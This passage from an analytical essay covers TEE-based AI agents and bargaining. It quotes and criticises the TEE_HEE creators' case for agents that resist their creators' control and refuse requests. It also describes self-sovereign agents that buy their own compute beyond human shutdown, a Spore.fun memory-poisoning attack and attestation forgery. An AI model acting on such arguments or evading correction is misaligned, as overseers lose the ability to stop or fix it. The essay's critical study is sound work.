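The joint text is the main evidence of Sun's view on how independent an AI should be, but it does not show which of the six wrote which lines or who wanted the changes. Sun gave a talk alone on 10 November 2024. Its summary in *TEE.salon DevCon Bangkok Edition* (2024) describes social games that people could play with TEEs, using the films *Inception* and *Paycheck* and the television series *Severance* as analogies, and does not mention oversight. Sun's earlier slides on commitment devices listed slowing agents down as one possible remedy for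 misaligned games, which is somewhat at odds with praise for an AI that can run away.

### Property and puppets

The creators compared an agent's memory, model and control loop to a body, and its accounts to property. They added that "true property is defined by what one can independently defend". Account-Link had made the milder claim, about Teleport, that enforceability limits property rights.

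The milder claim is right, since a right to exactly one post means little if nobody can stop a second. But being able to defend something is different from owning it. A thief can keep a stolen painting in a safe, and a baby can own a house without being able to defend it. TEE_HEE also did not defend its accounts independently, since it relied on Intel's chip and on people who kept the machine running.

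Nous Research's version also describes AIs as "genuine subjects" with a right to refuse requests that conflict with their interests. It gives no argument that TEE_HEE had interests, and because it calls the agent a pet rock, it is hard to tell how seriously the claim was meant.

Their best-known line is that an AI without an attestation of exclusive control over its accounts is only a "sophisticated puppet". By this standard, autonomy depends on who holds the password. Attestation addresses interference after launch but reveals little about how much the agent decides for itself. A program that posts a fixed list of a hundred sentences, all written in advance by a person, could take over an account exactly as TEE_HEE did and get the same kind of attestation quote. Conversely, an agent that plans and acts for days without help may run on a server whose owner could interfere but never does.

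### Independence and correction

Freedom from interference is useful when people give an agent something its operator could steal. Suppose Kim and Don each leave a deposit with an agent that pays out under agreed rules. Don has to trust Kim's cousin if the cousin has the key to the agent's wallet, but he can check the rules instead if the key exists only in a TEE.

Hu and colleagues found similar thinking among people who build such agents. They interviewed 13 people with experience deploying agents on blockchains or in TEEs, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels. They asked why people build these agents, what social roles the agents play, and who can govern them.

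Trust was the main motive. One developer said that an agent's token was safe from a sudden sale because the agent held the keys. Another said that AIs would not trick people as humans do. That is a poor reason for trust, since Hu and colleagues cite research on deception by language models. The interviewees disagreed about what makes an agent decentralised, and one pointed out that the models and the logic connecting them usually run elsewhere.

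The sample was small, and the researchers found much of it through the interviewees' own contacts. Most interviewees were builders, so the study provides little evidence about the people who use these agents or lose money through them. One recording was of a panel that included Andrew Miller, one of TEE_HEE's creators. The paper describes TEE_HEE as the first complete use of Eliza, a popular framework for AI agents, inside a TEE. Nous Research's account does not mention Eliza, and in Phala's timeline, Eliza's founder shared the idea only after TEE_HEE's creators had released the code.

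The central finding is that if an agent can prove nobody is able to interfere with it, nobody can correct it either. If the agent starts to spread lies or waste its money, the TEE protects it from its creators just as well as from thieves. A kill switch helps, but it gives whoever holds it the power over the agent that the TEE was meant to remove.

A TEE does not protect against bad input either. One interviewee described an attack on Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents issue tokens and breed new agents. Attackers flooded an agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned the token. They did not have to break into the TEE, because the falsehoods entered the agent's memory when it read its feed as usual.

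Agents can also do serious harm without an attacker to mislead them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, an attack by AI agents. It used more than 70,000 messages and files the agents posted and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning and actions. A TEE that kept such records secret would make an investigation much harder.

The dilemma is partly avoidable, because creators can keep the power to stop an agent without being able to speak for it. During TEE_HEE's first week, its creators could switch it off but could not post in its name, so followers could still believe that no creator had written its posts. However, switching it off would not have removed a harmful post, and might have left nobody able to access the account if the program could not resume and release the credentials.

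Attestation can also cover the rules for intervention. Interviewees suggested requiring several people to jointly approve an upgrade or freeze an agent. A TEE could enforce such a rule and prove to outsiders that no single person can override it. The choice of rule matters. Spore.fun's rule, for example, stops an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks, which removes unpopular agents but leaves a harmful one running as long as investors like it.

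In 2025 people could still stop most agents from outside. One interviewee said that agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or their access to a model. Such methods are becoming less reliable. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) points out that an agent can already pay to use open-weight models with cryptocurrency, without opening an account, and rent TEEs from networks such as Phala's. The paper cites Spore.fun as a case where no human could intervene to stop the agents. This is hard to reconcile with the interviewee's description of Spore.fun's kill switch, unless the paper means only that humans could not stop them.

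Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without people. Such agents might move between providers and countries, so punishing someone afterwards may not work. The paper's blog version proposes watching for unusual automated purchases of computing, making fully automated participation more expensive, and finding ways to tell people from machines. TEE_HEE's method could help with the last of these, but only for agents that choose to present an attestation, which an agent trying to pass for a person would not do.

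## Secure hardware for bargaining and forgetting, 2025 to 2026

TEE_HEE used a TEE to keep a password from its creators. Two papers Sun co-wrote in 2025 use the same hardware to let a buyer examine a secret without keeping it if the sale falls through.

### Arrow's information paradox

Suppose that Kim has found a cheaper way to make batteries and wants to sell it to Don. Don will not pay until he knows what the method is, but once he knows it, he has no need to pay. If he decides not to buy, he cannot give back what he has learned. This problem is called Arrow's information paradox, after the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962.

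The legal remedies are weak. A patent requires Kim to publish the method, which lets competitors look for ways around it. To enforce a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), Kim has to discover that Don used the method and prove it in court. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, which found that many investments never happen, apparently because founders fear imitation.

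### Bargaining inside a TEE

Stephenson, Sun and colleagues propose that Kim and Don each send an AI agent into a TEE to bargain for them. The TEE replaces the mediator whose honesty Sun questioned in 2023. The procedure has five steps.

1. Kim learns how valuable the invention is, but Don does not.
2. Each decides whether to use the TEE. If either refuses, there is no sale.
3. Don gives his agent a maximum budget. Kim gives the other agent the invention, or as much of it as the TEE can safely protect.
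4. Kim's agent shows the invention to Don's agent. They negotiate a price, and each then accepts or walks away.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to Don and the money to Kim. Otherwise it deletes the whole session.

Let ω be the invention's value if Don invests, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α₀ be the fraction of that value that Kim could earn without him. The agents split the gain from trade equally, so Kim's share of the value is θ = (1 + α₀)/2. If ω is 0.8 and α₀ is 0.2, Kim could earn 0.16 alone. A deal adds 0.64, so Don pays Kim 0.16 plus half of that gain, or 0.48, and keeps 0.32. Without the TEE, Kim would stay silent and Don would get nothing.

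Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the TEE is secure and the agents serve their owners perfectly, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price. The agents must also be able to value an invention, which may be the hardest condition to meet for a new kind of battery.

Even after the session is deleted, Don still knows whether there was a deal. He could tell his agent to buy the method unless it uses lithium. He would then learn from a failed deal that the method uses lithium, and could learn more from further sessions. Kim could limit the number of sessions, or insist on first reading Don's instructions to his agent.

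### How much a TEE can protect

TEEs have flaws, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among TEEs from several providers, in such a way that any *k* of them together can reconstruct it. Suppose that *k* providers conspire to steal it. Each has an independent probability *p* of exposing the plot, and each loses C if anyone does. The plot stays hidden with probability (1 − p)^k, and each conspirator then gets ω/k. Stealing does not pay as long as ω is no greater than

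Φ = kC(1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

The paper misprints the exponents in the line before this formula, but the formula itself follows from the assumptions. If *p* is 0.5, the limit is C for one provider and 21C for three, because three conspiring providers would escape detection only one time in eight and would have to share the proceeds. If an invention is worth more than Φ, Kim would disclose only part of it, which assumes that a part has some value.

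In an estimate meant to be realistic, the paper sets C at $7.5 billion, assuming that a provider caught stealing would lose its entire TEE business, and *p* at only 0.5%. It also assumes that larger plots are disproportionately easy to detect. Three conspirators out of five providers could then be deterred from stealing a secret worth up to about $1 billion. If the risks are independent, as in the formula above, the limit falls to about $340 million. Either limit applies to the total value of everything the conspirators could steal at once, which may include many customers' secrets.

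There is also a practical difficulty, because Don's agent has to read the invention to value it. If one TEE reassembles the pieces, an attacker could get the invention by breaking into that TEE alone. The TEEs could instead compute on the pieces jointly without reassembling them, but this would be very slow for a large language model.

### Agents that make mistakes

Now suppose Don's agent misses the correct price by a random amount. If it offers too little, Kim's agent refuses, and if it offers too much, Don overpays. With θ at 0.6, as in the example, Don's average gain falls to zero once the errors range up to 0.4 in either direction. Capping the agent's budget at 0.6, the correct price for the most valuable possible invention, raises that error threshold to 0.6 as well. Don can therefore profit on average even if his agent's errors sometimes exceed the correct price.

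Under the rule that Stephenson and colleagues analyse, half of all deals fail even when the errors are tiny, so their conclusion that such safeguards preserve most of the gains from trade is too optimistic. Kim's agent would reject an offer of 0.47 and leave Kim with 0.16. If the errors are small, Don can largely fix this by telling his agent to aim slightly above the correct price. If the errors are large, the extra payments can cost him more than he gains from the additional deals.

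### Forgetting on purpose

Schlegel and Sun generalised the deletion step in October 2025. Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill, X, that permanently erases chosen memories. A player can take it only once, in view of the other players, and remembers having taken it. Formally, the pill merges situations the player could previously tell apart, and no later event can separate them again.

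In their version of Arrow's paradox, an American agent wants to sell the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays in advance and holds the agent while it checks the list. If it rejects the list, its officers take X, which makes them forget the names, and the KGB gets its money back. If it buys the list, it can make the agent take X so that nobody else can buy the same names.

The last step is harder to reproduce with computers. Don's agent first sees Kim's invention inside the TEE, so deleting the session removes everything it learned. Kim had the invention beforehand and may have copies elsewhere. Attestation can show that a program deletes its own data, but not that no other copy exists.

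Forgetting can also replace a promise about prices. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same each day and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The pharmacist doesn't know this amount, but learns something about it if the customer buys on the first day.

A pharmacist who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, the price is 0.6 if the customer bought on the first and 0.3 if not. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to them. So 40% of customers buy twice and pay 0.9 in total, another 30% buy once for 0.3, and the pharmacist makes 0.45 per customer on average. (The paper's sum swaps the 40% and the 30%, but its total is correct.) A pharmacist who forgets the customer charges 0.5 on both days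 and makes 0.50 on average.

Schlegel and Sun stop at the pharmacist's revenue. Adding the customer's side changes the picture.

| Average over two days | Pharmacist remembers | Pharmacist forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's revenue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Customer's surplus | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.775 | 0.75 |

The customer loses more than the pharmacist gains, because fewer sales take place. Schlegel and Sun list this example among the cases where forgetting leads to "more efficient equilibria", but here forgetting helps only the pharmacist.

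The pharmacist also has a reason to cheat by only pretending to forget. A pharmacist who did this could charge 0.5 on the first day and offer 0.25 on the second to customers who had refused, which would raise average revenue to 0.5625. Customers therefore need proof that the pharmacist has forgotten, and a TEE could provide it only if the pharmacist kept no other record of the sale.

Efficiency does improve in another example, where a buyer and a carpet seller each hold out for a better price. A buyer who takes X can't remember how long the seller has held out, so the seller gains nothing by waiting and gives in. This saves time if the seller was bluffing, but if the seller really won't lower the price, the buyer never finds out and may miss a worthwhile purchase.

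Sometimes a whole group has to forget. A mafia that extorts a different business each day may kill an owner who offers too little, to frighten the others. It doesn't help if only one owner forgets, because killing him would still frighten the rest. If all the owners take X in front of the mafia, killing no longer builds a reputation, and a rational mafia accepts small payments. The owners must be fairly confident that the mafia is rational, because they will also forget any evidence that it isn't.

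Forgetting makes an agent's own planning harder. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, cite the NDAI proposal as one reason to study agents that forget. Finding the best plan for such an agent is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. Tewolde and colleagues tested algorithms on 61 problems, and a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny ones. A family of methods called regret matching quickly found plans that small adjustments could not improve, though better plans may exist.

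### Hardware or cryptography

In Nous Research's version of their 2024 text, Sun and the other creators of TEE_HEE say that exclusive ownership of an account is "only achievable via TEEs", and they rule out three cryptographic methods by name. The appendix to *NDAI Agreements* is more qualified, treating TEEs as the practical choice and describing what the alternatives could do.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an invention has some property without revealing how it works, but Don has to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds, but receives an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much. In 1944, for example, merely knowing that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival programme. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data,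 has similar problems when Don uses it to query the invention one property at a time.

Secure multi-party computation splits a secret among several parties, who compute on it together without any of them seeing the whole. This could give an AI agent a wallet key that no single person holds, which makes the 2024 claim too strong. Enough of the parties could still conspire to use the key, but a TEE also requires trust, because its users have to rely on the chip maker. Indistinguishability obfuscation would in theory let agents bargain inside a scrambled program that reveals only the result. Stephenson and colleagues accept that its guarantees would be stronger than a TEE's, because they would rest on mathematics, but no practical version exists.

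Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) draw a similar contrast in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. They argue that adding AI features to messaging apps, even when the AI runs in a TEE, conflicts with end-to-end encryption, which gives users mathematical guarantees.

### Forged attestations and Proof of Cloud

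The Flashbots newsletter issue that listed *Conditional Recall* also listed TEE.fail. This attack lets someone with physical access to a server extract the keys that protect Intel and AMD TEEs, including attestation keys, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix.

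A valid attestation from Don's own machine therefore proves little to Kim. Don could forge the quote, receive the invention on an ordinary computer and read it there. Kim can't rely on the formula for Φ either, because it assumes a real chance of detection. Someone who attacks their own machine at home is unlikely to be caught, and the limit approaches zero as *p* does.

Before TEE.fail became public, Flashbots researchers had proposed a defence called Proof of Cloud, which is evidence that the hardware belongs to a known data-centre operator. Their version pairs Intel's quote with a record from a second security chip. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a simpler alternative, in which a cloud company signs a statement that it owns a particular machine, and a customer matches the statement to the identity in the quote.

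In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue that neither method is enough alone. Intel's method is easier to adopt but does not check the software that manages the virtual machine. Flashbots' method checks it but is more complicated to install. Both depend on the cloud company's records. If a dishonest employee removed a machine from the building, the machine could keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the company withdrew it.

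Adoption was still patchy in mid-2026. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment by a former Flashbots engineer, reports that Intel had not released the tools for its scheme. A separate Proof of Cloud alliance relied on human witnesses to confirm who controlled each machine. Every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks already restricted who could join or began doing so. Someone had once asked the engineer whether a decentralised network of TEEs could safely hold a billion dollars, roughly the sum in the NDAI estimate. The engineer answered no, but hoped it would become possible.

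By August 2026 there was a working check for one provider, Google, which had published a registry of its machines. Flashbots had added the registry to the software that verifies its attestations, so Kim and Don could confirm that their agents would meet in a Google data centre.

Knowing the location does not stop every attack. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's TEE that lets whoever controls the host system forge attestations. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from an attested server to a compromised one. Physical attacks have advanced too. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that an attacker could use a small, cheap device to forge attestations on Intel's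 TDX.

### Testing the model on real AI agents

Interest in NDAI has continued despite these attacks, and Quintus Kilbourn spoke about it at one of the gatherings Flashbots hosted in July 2026. But the theory also depends on agents that share secrets freely inside a TEE and don't reveal them outside it.

Bottazzi and Park began to doubt this after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances (*Security awareness in LLM agents*, 2026). They expected language models to form more alliances if a failed negotiation left no trace, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

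Bottazzi and Park then gave ten language models the role of Kim's agent. The prompt explained the NDAI proposal, and a buyer's agent asked for the technical details of one of ten inventions. The prompt had four versions, and each model answered every combination of version and invention five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten models, scored how much of the secret each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

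| Information given to the seller's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

In the theory, the first score should be 0 and the third should be 1. Naming the general approach was enough to score 0.2, so the first score is less alarming than it looks. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still had disclosure scores of 0.629 and 0.587 when told that they were not in a TEE.

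A passed check affected models very differently, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.237 to 0.640 and lowering GPT-4o's from 0.750 to 0.219. More than half of GPT-4o's replies in that version disclosed nothing, and the scores do not show whether it was being cautious or had mishandled the check. A failed check reduced disclosure in all ten models. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety. The claim about detecting danger overstates GPT-5.2's reliability, since its disclosure was still 0.437 after a failed check.

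The test was also a little unfair to the cautious models. None of them ran in a TEE, and the "attestation" was a few lines of text they could not verify. Even a sensible negotiator might hold back some details in a first reply. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the individual scores matter less than the variation between them.

Holding back too much reduces the payoff in the NDAI model, but not disastrously. If the score of 0.468 meant that Kim's agent disclosed that fraction of the invention's value, Kim would end up with about 0.31 in the earlier example, including what the undisclosed part is worth to Kim alone. That is less than 0.48 but better than 0.16.

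Kim may not need an agent that can judge its surroundings. In the procedure Stephenson and colleagues describe, Kim decides whether to use the TEE before giving the agent anything. An ordinary program could check the quote and the machine's location, and hand over the invention only if both checks pass. The agent would then need only an instruction to disclose everything, although Bottazzi and Park did not test whether models would follow one.
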